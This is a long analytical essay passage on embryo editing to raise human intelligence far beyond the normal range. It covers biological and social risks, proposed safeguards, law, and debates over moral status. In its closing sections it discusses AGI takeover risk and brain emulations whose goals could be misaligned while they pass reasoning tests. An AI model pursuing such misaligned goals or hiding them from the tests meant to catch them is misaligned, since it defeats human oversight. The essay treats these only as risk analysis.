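A drug trial compares treated people with similar untreated people, but at +7 SD there are no similar people. The nearest substitute would be siblings conceived without editing. If the enhanced children had more epilepsy than their siblings, the cause could be the editing process, the chosen variants or the high ability itself. To separate these causes, a laboratory would have to edit some embryos at hundreds of irrelevant places in the genome, which would expose those children to the risks of editing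 for no benefit.

The first groups would also be small. If a clinic produced 30 enhanced children and all were healthy, the true rate of some serious disorder could still be nearly 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent at the same confidence would take about 300 children, all healthy.

Even 300 healthy children would reveal nothing about diseases of old age. Alzheimer's disease starts to become common at age 65, which a child born in 2040 would reach in 2105. Visscher and colleagues note that a genetic variant may play different roles at different times and in different kinds of cell, and that geneticists know little about this. If clinics created 100 enhanced children a year without waiting for results, 2,000 would exist before the first turned 20.

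None of these children could have consented to the experiment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen concedes this in his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, but replies that parents could also predispose the baby to be exceptionally healthy and sane. That would compensate the child without obtaining consent, and it relies on the same kind of genetic prediction, which may be unreliable. Adults could consent to having their own brain cells edited, but he optimistically estimates that this would add at most 2 or 3 SDs, because so much of an adult brain's development is over. Only a volunteer already near +4 or +5 SD could exceed the human range this way.

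The changes may also outlive the person, because children inherit edited variants. One participant in an online discussion, *People who want genius superbabies*, was too optimistic in arguing that regression to the mean would undo most of the effects in one generation. Regression happens because children don't inherit their parents' luck, which doesn't apply to edited variants. If editing raised someone by 7 SDs and that person had children with an unedited partner, the children would average +3.5 SD in the additive model. The gain would fall below 1 SD only among the great-grandchildren. Two enhanced parents would pass on all of it, and another participant expected enhanced people to want children like themselves.

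### Biological risks

Benson-Tilsen collected several dozen possible harms in *Downside risks of genomic selection* (2022). He does not rank them, and he considers some unlikely or fixable. One of his main concerns is that the body's systems work together only within a certain range, which he calls the "regime of adaptedness". For example, someone who can lift a weight can't lift four times as much by burning four times the calories.

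His example is Robert Wadlow, an American who grew to 2.72 metres, about 15 SDs above the average man. Wadlow had circulation problems and died at 22. The hormonal disorder that made him tall may also have harmed him in other ways, so we can't be sure that height alone was responsible. If it was, the problem was an extreme kind of epistasis. Any 50 height variants would add up harmlessly, because the heart can supply a body a few centimetres taller than usual, but 1,000 of them together would overload the heart. Shawn Bradley was healthy at about +7 SD in height, so he had evidently not reached that point.

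Benson-Tilsen suggests what might go wrong in a brain enhanced beyond the existing human range. Genetic variants that promote new cells or connections could also promote tumours. Tightly packed tissue could obstruct the flow of fluid around the brain or the removal of waste. The corpus callosum might run out of capacity. He gives no probabilities for these problems and asks readers how likely they are.

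A change can also do harm by working too well. In another of his examples, a child has two strong layers of immune defence. The outer layer stops nearly every infection, so the inner one never gets the exposure it needs to develop and fails when a serious infection gets through. Each layer would look beneficial in a study of ordinary people.

Researchers can't use polygenic scores to identify combinations of genetic variants that kill before birth, because they calculate the scores from people who survived to be born. A laboratory would notice if its embryos kept dying, but a combination that left the embryo healthy and damaged the adult would be harder to detect.

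The usual form of CRISPR gene editing cuts both strands of the DNA. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports that in human embryos this has caused large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. Base editing, a newer method that changes one DNA letter at a time, is more precise, and two recent studies have used it in early human embryos.

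Precision matters more as the number of edits grows. If each edit had a 1 percent chance of causing serious damage, ten edits would carry a risk of about 10 percent, and 500 edits a risk of more than 99 percent. To keep the total risk of 500 edits to 10 percent, the chance per edit would have to be about 1 in 5,000.

Another problem is mosaicism, in which some of an embryo's cells carry a change and others don't. If a tenth of the cells had an error and a laboratory tested five of them, it would miss the error 59 percent of the time. Editing a stem cell first, growing many copies and making sperm or eggs from them would avoid mosaicism, because the laboratory could read the genome before creating an embryo. But cells grown in a dish for a long time tend to accumulate mutations that help them multiply, including some that cause cancer. The cells must also regain the chemical marks that switch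 genes on and off in a normal embryo. Benson-Tilsen calls restoring these marks the main bottleneck for germline engineering.

Editing errors are nevertheless the easiest of these risks to control, because a laboratory can check the genome it made against the one it intended to make. It has no similar reference for checking whether the intended genome would be safe for the person who carries it.

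### Traits that nobody measured

Parents or clinics would choose a genome by scoring it on a list of traits, such as ability, heart disease and depression. The scoring would not prevent changes in traits missing from the list. Benson-Tilsen gives wisdom and kindness as examples, for which there may never be a good polygenic score.

Breeders have a formula for the size of the change. Let *X* be the trait they select and *Y* another trait, both measured in SDs. The *genetic correlation* *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, describes how far genetic effects on the two traits go together. If *h*² is the heritability of each trait, then

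$$\Delta Y = r\,\frac{h_Y}{h_X}\,\Delta X$$

Suppose that ability and patience are equally heritable and have a genetic correlation of −0.1. A gain of 7 SDs in ability should then lower patience by 0.7 SD (0.1 × 7). The average enhanced person would be less patient than about three-quarters of the population. If the least patient 1 percent of ordinary people have serious difficulties in life, about 5 percent of enhanced people would too.

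The same correlation would have a barely noticeable effect in a smaller enhancement. A gain of 15 IQ points would reduce patience by 0.1 SD and raise the share of people with serious difficulties from 1 percent to 1.3 percent. The first modest uses of a technology could therefore look harmless and still be a poor guide to the effects of a +7 SD enhancement.

If researchers could measure patience, they could avoid the loss while giving up little of the gain in ability. With perfect genetic scores for both traits, the same amount of genetic change could leave patience where it was and raise ability by 6.97 SDs, about half an IQ point less than if patience were ignored. Real scores are imperfect, and if the score for patience captured a quarter of its genetic variation, holding that score steady would prevent only about a quarter of the loss.

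Participants in *People who want genius superbabies* disagreed about how much this matters. One pointed out that known personality traits usually correlate with IQ at below 0.3, and often below 0.2. At a correlation of 0.25, people at +4 SD in ability would average +1 SD on the other trait, a level that one person in six exceeds. He thought a difference of that size might be noticeable but would be mild. At +7 SD in ability, the average shift would be 1.75 SD, a level that one person in 25 exceeds. His figures also come from traits that psychologists already measure and from people within the existing human range.

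The same participant argued that there are so many ways to raise ability that designers could choose one with few side effects. He imagined IQ as the sum of 10,000 coin flips, 1,000 of them known to researchers. About half of the known coins would already be favourable, leaving 500 to change. A gain of 3 SDs would require changing 150 of those, and two random plans would share only 30 percent of their changes. A gain of 7 SDs would require changing 350, and two random plans would share 70 percent. Designers would therefore have less choice for larger gains, where avoiding side effects matters most, although better scores with more known variants would restore some of it.

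A badly chosen measure can also select for unintended traits. Researchers often use years of schooling as a stand-in for ability because it is easy to record. But people also stay in school because they are diligent, obedient or fond of exams, so selecting for schooling would change personality as well.

### Growing up without equals

Some risks would exist even if the biology went perfectly. A city of ten million has perhaps 130,000 children of any given age, about four of whom are above +4 SD. A child at +7 SD would be as far above that level as a child at +3 SD is above the average classmate. Benson-Tilsen writes that such children might lack the peers, mentors and institutions that help other children grow up, and that their parents might find them hard to help.

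There is little direct evidence on how serious this would be. The people in the top 1 in 10,000 were about as satisfied with their lives as anyone else. But the American psychologist Leta Hollingworth, who followed twelve children in *Children Above 180 IQ* (1942), thought that an IQ between about 125 and 155 was best for getting on with others, and that children far above that range often found no companions. Her scores came from an older method that gave higher figures than modern tests, so the children were probably nearer +4 SD than +5. The sample was also small, and the children had come to her attention because they were unusual.

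Isolation could affect judgement as well as happiness. One worry in the online discussion was that very able people become overconfident because others correct them too seldom. Others could still correct a mathematician at +7 SD, since checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, but claims about politics, ethics or other people's motives can't be checked this way. If a teenager at +7 SD held to a strange conclusion despite everyone's advice, a psychiatrist might be unable to tell whether it was an insight or the start of a delusion. Enhanced people could check each other's reasoning, which is a reason to create more than one, though they might all make the same mistakes if they had the same edits.

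Benson-Tilsen warns that governments or ideological movements could also press enhanced children into serving their causes, and that parents who paid for a trait might value the child for it. His own proposal could put similar pressure on them, because he wants people at +7 SD so that they can solve problems he thinks nobody alive can solve in time.

### Ways to limit the risk

The proposed safeguards differ in which harms they could catch and how long they would take.

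| Safeguard | What it could prevent or reveal | What it would miss | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target above +7 SD | Harms that begin above that level | Harms that begin below it | None |
| Gains of 10 IQ points per generation | Harms that grow gradually and appear by early adulthood | Diseases of later life | About 260 years from the average to +7 SD |
| Keeping each part of the body within its known range | Overload of any organ or quantity that doctors measure | New combinations and unmeasured quantities | A few years of data analysis |
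| Animal experiments first | Editing errors, failures of development, some lifelong harms | Harms to human judgement, and the effects of human combinations | 2 to 3 years for mice, about 30 for monkeys |

The +7 SD ceiling comes from Benson-Tilsen's *Overview*. He chose it because he thinks guiding the development of advanced AI will take philosophical ability beyond that of anyone now alive. Changing how humans come into being already has many risks, and he thinks going further would add unnecessary risk. He therefore based the ceiling on what he thinks people need, not on evidence about what a brain can tolerate. The ceiling applies to the genome's design, so some children could still exceed it. If the environment accounts for half of the variance in IQ, about one in 13 children with a genome designed for +7 SD would exceed +8 SD.

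Small steps would do more to supply the missing examples. A participant in the online discussion said that humanity should ideally gain about 10 IQ points per generation and observe the results before going further. If everyone took part and the spread of ability stayed the same, one step would raise the number of living people above +6 SD from eight to about 400 and produce about one person above +7 SD. A second step would produce about 60 people above +7 SD. The first examples would therefore appear after decades, long before the average person reached that level.

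This depends on nearly universal use. If only 1 percent of births took part, the first step would add about four people above +6 SD. But nearly universal use would also expose a whole generation to any harm from the change that took 50 years to appear. If each generation had to reach 60 before the next step was taken, reaching +7 SD would take more than 600 years.

Keeping each part of the body within its known range would take the least time. For any one normally distributed trait, such as head size, about 11 million living people are above +3 SD, and doctors can check how healthy they are. A designer could then reject any genome predicted to push a trait past the levels found in healthy people. The rule would have to cover totals, such as the brain's energy use and blood flow, as well as single parts. Researchers could also examine people who already have the highest polygenic scores for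 ability, as the discussion suggested. But even the highest score of any living person is less than half of what +7 SD in ability would need.

Animal experiments can show whether a laboratory can make hundreds of edits and still get a healthy adult. Researchers could choose variants that affect learning in mice, combine them until the mice were far beyond any ordinary mouse, and follow them into old age within three years. Monkeys would be a closer model to humans but take about four years to mature. Neither could test a set of human variants, which would have different effects in another species' genome. Some of the animals would be malformed and suffer, as Benson-Tilsen acknowledges.

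The best sequence would probably start with animals and studies of living people, continue with a small group of children enhanced to a level that people already reach, and then pause until they had grown up. *The principle of genomic liberty*, a proposal from the Berkeley Genomics Project, relies on such children, once grown, to judge their parents' choices. It would therefore allow bans on edits that left someone unable to describe their own state of mind. Their testimony would be valuable, but at 20 they couldn't yet report on diseases that appear in middle age.

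### What academies, critics and the law allow

Official bodies look more favourably on preventing disease than on enhancement. If a child has a 50 percent chance of inheriting a fatal disease, a procedure with a 5 percent risk of serious harm could leave the child much better off. A child who would have been healthy anyway would face the same risk with no health benefit to offset it.

The American National Academies considered this boundary in their 2017 report on human genome editing. They found little basis for calling any one condition normal, given how widely people vary, but still recommended that regulators not authorise trials for purposes other than treating or preventing disease or disability. In 2020 an international commission convened by the American academies and Britain's Royal Society proposed limiting the first uses of heritable editing to serious diseases caused by a single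 gene. Neither recommendation would allow editing to raise general ability. Daley (2019) counted more than 60 groups that had reported on genome editing, and nearly all of them said it was too early to use it in embryos intended for pregnancy.

Critics think that editing many genes in an embryo is too risky, even to prevent disease. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), published in the same issue of *Nature* as the projections by Visscher and colleagues, argues that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026), Smith and Hunt oppose any use for at least ten years. They cite unproven safety, unresolved ethical questions and a lack of medical need, which is the strongest of the three objections to enhancement because the child isn't ill.

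The base-editing experiments of 2026 intensified the dispute. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hunt that the work restored the possibility of therapeutic editing, which she had ruled out six years earlier. Knoepfler (2026) called for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, objected that making it easier to edit many genes in an embryo also makes it easier to imagine editing traits that depend on many genes.

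Visscher and colleagues think regulation could confine polygenic editing to reducing disease and promoting well-being. They admit that the line between medicine and enhancement is blurred, since lowering blood pressure could count as either. Raising ability to +7 SD would clearly be enhancement, but a clinic could approach it through a series of borderline changes.

Current law mostly doesn't make the distinction and bans pregnancies from edited embryos for any purpose. Hunt counts 70 countries whose laws reflect the view that heritable editing is too dangerous. Creating babies this way is illegal in the United States, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), but the start-up Origin Genomics is testing editors on stem cells from donated embryos and aims to prevent inherited disease. Undark (2026) described a meeting organized by the Berkeley Genomics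 Project where there was clear interest in going further and engineering smarter and stronger people.

Japan has gone further by adding criminal penalties. UA.News reports in *Japan will introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing* (2026) that parliament passed the law on 17 July 2026, to take effect on 24 July 2027. The law forbids placing edited embryos, sperm or eggs in a person's reproductive tract but allows basic research under government supervision. Tsutomu Sawai of Hiroshima University warned that people could travel to countries with weaker rules. In a survey cited by Visscher and colleagues, 64 percent of respondents in India favoured editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed.

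A ban on edited embryos might not cover iterated embryo selection, which involves no editing. However, iterated selection would need laboratory-made sperm and eggs, which many countries regulate separately. The Berkeley proposal would replace most such bans with a right of parents to choose their children's genomes, but would let governments forbid traits far outside human variation and large genetic changes that nobody has shown to be safe. A first attempt at +7 SD could fall under both exceptions.

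## Risks to other people from minds above the human range

Bans on editing embryos mainly protect the child who would be born. But a healthy, happy person at +7 SD could still endanger everyone else by using their ability badly or by inventing something that others misuse.

### Greater ability without better morals

The philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend an argument they first published in 2008. It has four premises:

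1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people.
3. In a population of billions, a few people will want to do so unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals that much.

They conclude that cognitive enhancement makes the world more dangerous in one respect until effective *moral enhancement* exists. They define moral enhancement as strengthening altruism and the sense of justice through genetic or other biological methods as well as education.

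The bioethicist Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, rejected the premise that harming people is easier than helping them. His main example was Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a bomber on a plane carrying 290 people and probably saved them all. Persson and Savulescu reply that such opportunities are rare, whereas most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd. A life also depends on many conditions at once, so removing any one of them is enough to end it, but nobody can secure them all.

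They are right about this, but the danger also depends on how many people become able to cause a catastrophe. If *n* people have the ability and each has an independent chance *p* of trying, the chance that at least one tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose that causing some catastrophe requires an ability of at least +4 SD, and that one in a million people with that ability would try. With 260,000 people above +4 SD, the chance of an attempt is 23 percent. If everyone gained 15 IQ points, 11 million people would be above that level and an attempt would be almost certain. Adding a hundred people at +7 SD instead would raise the 23 percent chance by less than 0.01 percentage points.

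This danger therefore comes mostly from widespread enhancement inside the existing human range. The exception is a person at +7 SD who invents a weapon that less able people can use. If the invention lowered the ability required from +4 SD to +3 SD, it would have the same effect as giving everyone 15 IQ points.

Harris's better objection is that moral improvement is largely cognitive. Racism, for example, usually involves false beliefs, and he credits education, public disapproval and law with reducing it. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) also argues that the two kinds of enhancement can't be cleanly separated. But while the decline of racism is evidence that education helps, it doesn't show that a more able person with the same education would behave better.

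Other critics point out that moral enhancement requires scientific progress. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, argues that cognitive enhancement could speed up that progress, and Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that opposing cognitive enhancement would therefore threaten moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu answer that they never proposed a halt and that researchers can pursue both. On that reading, their argument gives a reason to spend more on moral enhancement but no reason to stay below +7 SD.

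### Agar's case against radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar supports *moderate* enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or close to what people can already reach, but opposes *radical* enhancement, which goes far beyond those levels. His examples of radical enhancement in *Truly Human Enhancement* include running a marathon in fifteen minutes (about 170 kilometres an hour), living for a thousand years, and thinking a thousand times faster and more accurately than anyone can now.

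He accepts that such abilities would be useful, but he objects on the premise that we should judge a possible future by our current values. We value many achievements, such as those in sport and science, because we can imagine ourselves taking part in them. He argues that radical enhancement would replace these values, and that the enhanced person might no longer be able to recognise the change as a mistake. Unenhanced people would lose something too, because human achievements would seem less worthwhile beside superhuman ones. Chess is evidence against that last claim, since people still play and watch it even though no human can beat the best programs.

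John Danaher, another philosopher, objected that the change could be gradual, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. Agar replied in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* that people have reason to prevent dementia even when it develops slowly. The comparison shows that a gradual change can be bad. But dementia destroys abilities that people value, and the dispute is about whether greater ability would destroy anything comparable.

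The objection may not apply to +7 SD. That level is only about one SD above the most able living people, so it may count as "close to" what people can already reach. A child enhanced before birth would also have no earlier values to lose. The objection applies much better to a simulated brain running a thousand times faster.

### Whether far more able people would count for more

*Moral status* is how much a being matters morally in its own right. Most people think a person has a higher moral status than a mouse, and that all persons have the same status. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) argues that enhancement could create *post-persons*, whose status would be higher than ours, and that creating them would be wrong.

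The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that anyone who can reason about what to do is a person, and that additional ability doesn't raise their moral status further. Mihailov and Dragomir (2018) describe Agar's reply in *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?* Agar counts three levels of moral status so far (rocks at zero, then animals that can feel, then persons) and infers that there is probably a fourth. Nobody can say what ability would qualify a being for the fourth level, but Agar expects this because people usually can't properly understand a mental ability they lack.

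Mihailov and Dragomir object that rocks have no moral status. They argue that the other two levels, animals and persons, don't form a series that anyone could extend, because animals matter for their capacity to feel and persons for their capacity to reason. They add that better moral understanding might lead people to treat more beings as equals, as the civil rights and women's rights movements did.

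Some people are already 7 SDs apart in IQ, such as a person with an IQ of 55 and a person with an IQ of 160. Hardly anyone thinks doctors may sacrifice the first to save the second. This supports Buchanan's threshold within the existing human range, but it doesn't rule out another threshold above that range.

A claim to higher status can do harm even if it is false. American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many of whom officials had labelled mentally deficient. According to IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, the right response to biological differences is solidarity among equal citizens, together with wider access to enhancement. That principle would protect ordinary people only if enhanced people accepted it too.

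Agar thinks that if post-persons existed, it could become *permissible* to sacrifice ordinary people for post-persons' benefit, for instance in lethal medical experiments. He expects ordinary people to be worse off overall, just as rhesus monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, objects to this comparison because humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas the argument assumes that post-persons would do only what was morally justified. If morality required post-persons to compensate people for any harm, ordinary people might be no worse off.

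Douglas adds that the value of post-persons' lives could outweigh the harm to everyone else. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) makes the related objection that Agar's argument favours ordinary persons. These replies concern whether creating post-persons would be wrong. Even if it would not be, ordinary persons could still be harmed.

### Whether enhanced people would be a second species

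In a 2025 online exchange about gene editing, one critic argued that people far above the human range would be like a second intelligent species. Humans often treat animals badly because they consider them less intelligent, and groups with better technology have often treated other peoples badly. Enhanced people might treat the rest of us the same way.

People with minds above the human range would not literally be another species. *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature* (Kornienko, 2025) notes that any two people differ at about 3 million places in the genome, and that a human and a Neanderthal differ at about three times as many. In a simple additive model, +7 SD takes about 700 changes, or about 0.02 percent of the number of differences between two ordinary people. Kornienko argues that a new species would also have to be reproductively isolated, which would require strict control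 over who had children with whom.

But a group doesn't need to be a separate species to dominate others, so those who rejected the critic's analogy relied on other differences. They argued that enhanced people would be few and would grow up in ordinary human families, and that today's most able people show no wish to get rid of everyone else. They also argued that people can't rapidly redesign themselves, as an advanced AI might, because each new generation takes decades.

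The argument from small numbers conflicts with the main reason for wanting such people. If a few hundred people at +7 SD could solve problems that no one else has solved, a few hundred might also be enough to do enormous damage. One defender guessed that 99 percent of people are kind or at least harmless, even when they could do harm. If so, a thousand enhanced people would include ten who were neither. Another participant expected at least 20 percent of Americans to support harming him or people he cares about.

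The slow pace of human reproduction is a better reason for reassurance, since it would give others time to respond. Forming anything like a separate class would also take far more than one person at +7 SD. But a hundred such people would outnumber the living people above +6 SD by about twelve to one, and nobody outside the group could easily check their reasoning. Very able people today usually have critics of similar ability, so this danger depends partly on exceeding the existing human range.

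### How enhancement could change what people value

An ordinary upbringing would offer less protection if enhancement caused *value drift*, a change in a mind's values as a side effect of changing its abilities. For an embryo, the change is relative to the person who would otherwise have grown up. Even a weak negative genetic correlation between ability and kindness could make someone at +7 SD noticeably less kind, as in the earlier example of patience.

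Some participants in the 2025 exchange wanted parents to select for empathy as well. One advocate of editing replied that personality depends on combinations of genes more than ability does, so predicting it would probably take data on at least a few million people. A critic thought this sounded like AI development, where companies make their systems more capable and leave good behaviour for later.

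According to Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, value drift is a much greater danger with brain emulation than with other methods. Genetic changes, drugs and implants modify a normal human brain, whereas the makers of an emulation would have to build a whole working mind, copying what they could and filling in the rest by trial and error. People's values develop through a human childhood, but nothing similar would shape the parts engineers filled in.

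He expects the worst errors in the structures beneath the cortex, which strongly influence what people want. Their physiology is more varied than the cortex's, so modeling them accurately would take more research. An emulation might therefore become good at reasoning while its motives were still badly wrong, and tests of reasoning wouldn't reveal the problem.

An emulation would have one safety advantage over a child designed for +7 SD, because its makers could compare it with the person they had scanned and pause it if the two behaved differently. But the comparison would become less useful as engineers made the emulation more capable than that person. Emulations also lack the limits that make a second species of humans seem unlikely, since their size isn't restricted by a skull and new copies don't have to grow up. Benson-Tilsen's ranking of the methods is therefore plausible, though nobody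 has built a human emulation to test it.

### Whether more able people would make AI safer

Benson-Tilsen thinks these risks are worth taking because he expects a greater danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI). He uses the term for AI whose flexible intelligence and ability to improve itself would let it take over the world. Much of his case depends on the assumption that AGI would kill everyone unless researchers first solved *alignment*, the problem of making its goals safe for people.

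His *HIA and X-risk part 1*, from November 2025, sets out why human intelligence amplification (HIA) might reduce the danger. One argument is the *reversal test*. If making people less able would not reduce the risk, and today's level of ability is unlikely to be the best one by coincidence, then making people more able probably would reduce it. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, from January 2026, he raises a possible objection, which is that today's level might be the best one because laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are now.

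Part 1 starts from Persson and Savulescu's premise that harm is easier than benefit, but draws the opposite conclusion, that extra ability should help good projects more than bad ones, particularly when there will be only one chance to get something right. For example, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a successful operation requires a great deal of knowledge.

Both conclusions can be correct, for different harms. Extra ability adds little to the risk of harms that people can already cause easily, but it may make new ones possible. On Benson-Tilsen's own view, AGI is a harm of the second kind, because nobody yet knows how to build it.

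He suggests two further benefits. If many highly able people were curing diseases and creating wealth, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI. Today's AI researchers would also find it harder to dismiss a warning that AGI is too dangerous if it came from people who were obviously more able than they are. One reader doubted the first benefit, because developers expect AGI to be cheaper than brilliant humans and to arrive much sooner.

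Part 2 collects reasons to expect the opposite. Benson-Tilsen doesn't endorse all of them, although he says some give him pause. He divides AGI research into "Red" work, which extends proven methods with huge computing resources, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas. Blue work would gain more from extra ability because it lacks difficult ideas. It is also harder to regulate, since people can do it on ordinary computers. Persuading the public and passing laws mainly take time and effort, so AI researchers might get ahead of regulators.

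Enhancement might also help alignment research less than it helps research that makes AI more powerful. Alignment research offers fewer informative experiments, is harder to divide among many people, and depends more on patience and judgement. If AGI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 30, doubling the speed of both would bring them to 10 and 15 years, and AGI would still arrive first. Enhancement helps in this example only if it speeds up alignment at least one and a half times as much as it speeds up AGI.

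The most general worry is that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser. Part 2 compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. A reader similarly argued that good strategic judgement may have little to do with IQ, since about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the risks of AI.

In his reply, Benson-Tilsen suggested that such judgement takes high ability combined with other rare traits. If it required ability above +4 SD and an independent trait above +2 SD, about 6,000 living people would have both. Giving everyone 15 IQ points would raise the number to about 250,000. But the number of people that able who were also reckless would grow by the same factor, so his reply doesn't show whether the world would become safer.

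Most of these effects would begin with gains inside the existing human range. Going beyond that range would add the risk that society is bad at teaching, supporting or correcting people unlike anyone before them. However, Part 2 suggests that alignment most needs a few extremely able people, while work on more powerful AI also benefits from many moderately able ones. If so, a small number of people at +7 SD might be safer than a 15-point gain for everyone. But Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be available to all.

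### Whether children born now would grow up in time

A critic of *New cause area*, a 2026 post in favour of amplification, pointed out that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. The technology for +7 SD also doesn't exist yet. A participant in the discussion of part 2 guessed that it could be ready in 5 to 10 years with $200 million to $1 billion of funding. On that guess, the first researchers would start work between about 2051 and 2061.

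Another participant expected AGI in 5 to 20 years, which he said was a longer forecast than those of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. *FAQ Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* (2026) concedes that genetic enhancement of future children is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. But it argues that nobody should be confident AGI will come that soon, partly because current AI gets most of its skills from human data. This judgement is disputed, and the technology is changing quickly.

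The FAQ also argues that enhancement is worth pursuing even if AGI will probably come soon. If an intervention would save the world in year 40 instead of year 50, its value is the chance that AGI arrives between those years. With a constant annual chance *h*, that is

$$(1-h)^{40}-(1-h)^{50}$$

The FAQ calculates this for annual chances of 5 and 10 percent. The table adds two more annual chances and shows the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after 30 years, when the first enhanced researchers might be starting work.

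| Annual chance of AGI | Median wait | No AGI after 30 years | AGI arrives between years 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 55% | 8% |
| 5% | 14 years | 21% | 5% |
| 10% | 7 years | 4% | 1% |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Reducing the risk of human extinction by even 1 percentage point would be enormously valuable, so the small percentages don't defeat the argument. But the figures in the last column hold only if enhanced people are certain to succeed. If they had a one-in-five chance, the benefit at a 5 percent annual chance would fall from 5 percentage points to 1. Any extra risk from faster AI research would also have to be subtracted from that figure.

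Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. According to the FAQ, it probably wouldn't be faster overall, because nobody knows which intervention would work and each experiment could take months or years. A new brain treatment also starts with one volunteer at a time, without the large datasets that genetic methods use.

Enhancing people quickly also conflicts with doing it safely. The participant who expected AGI in 5 to 20 years guessed that a cautious programme, in which each modestly enhanced generation grew up before the next began, would take about 50 years to produce gains of even 20 to 30 IQ points. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, the probability that it would not have arrived by then is about 8 percent.
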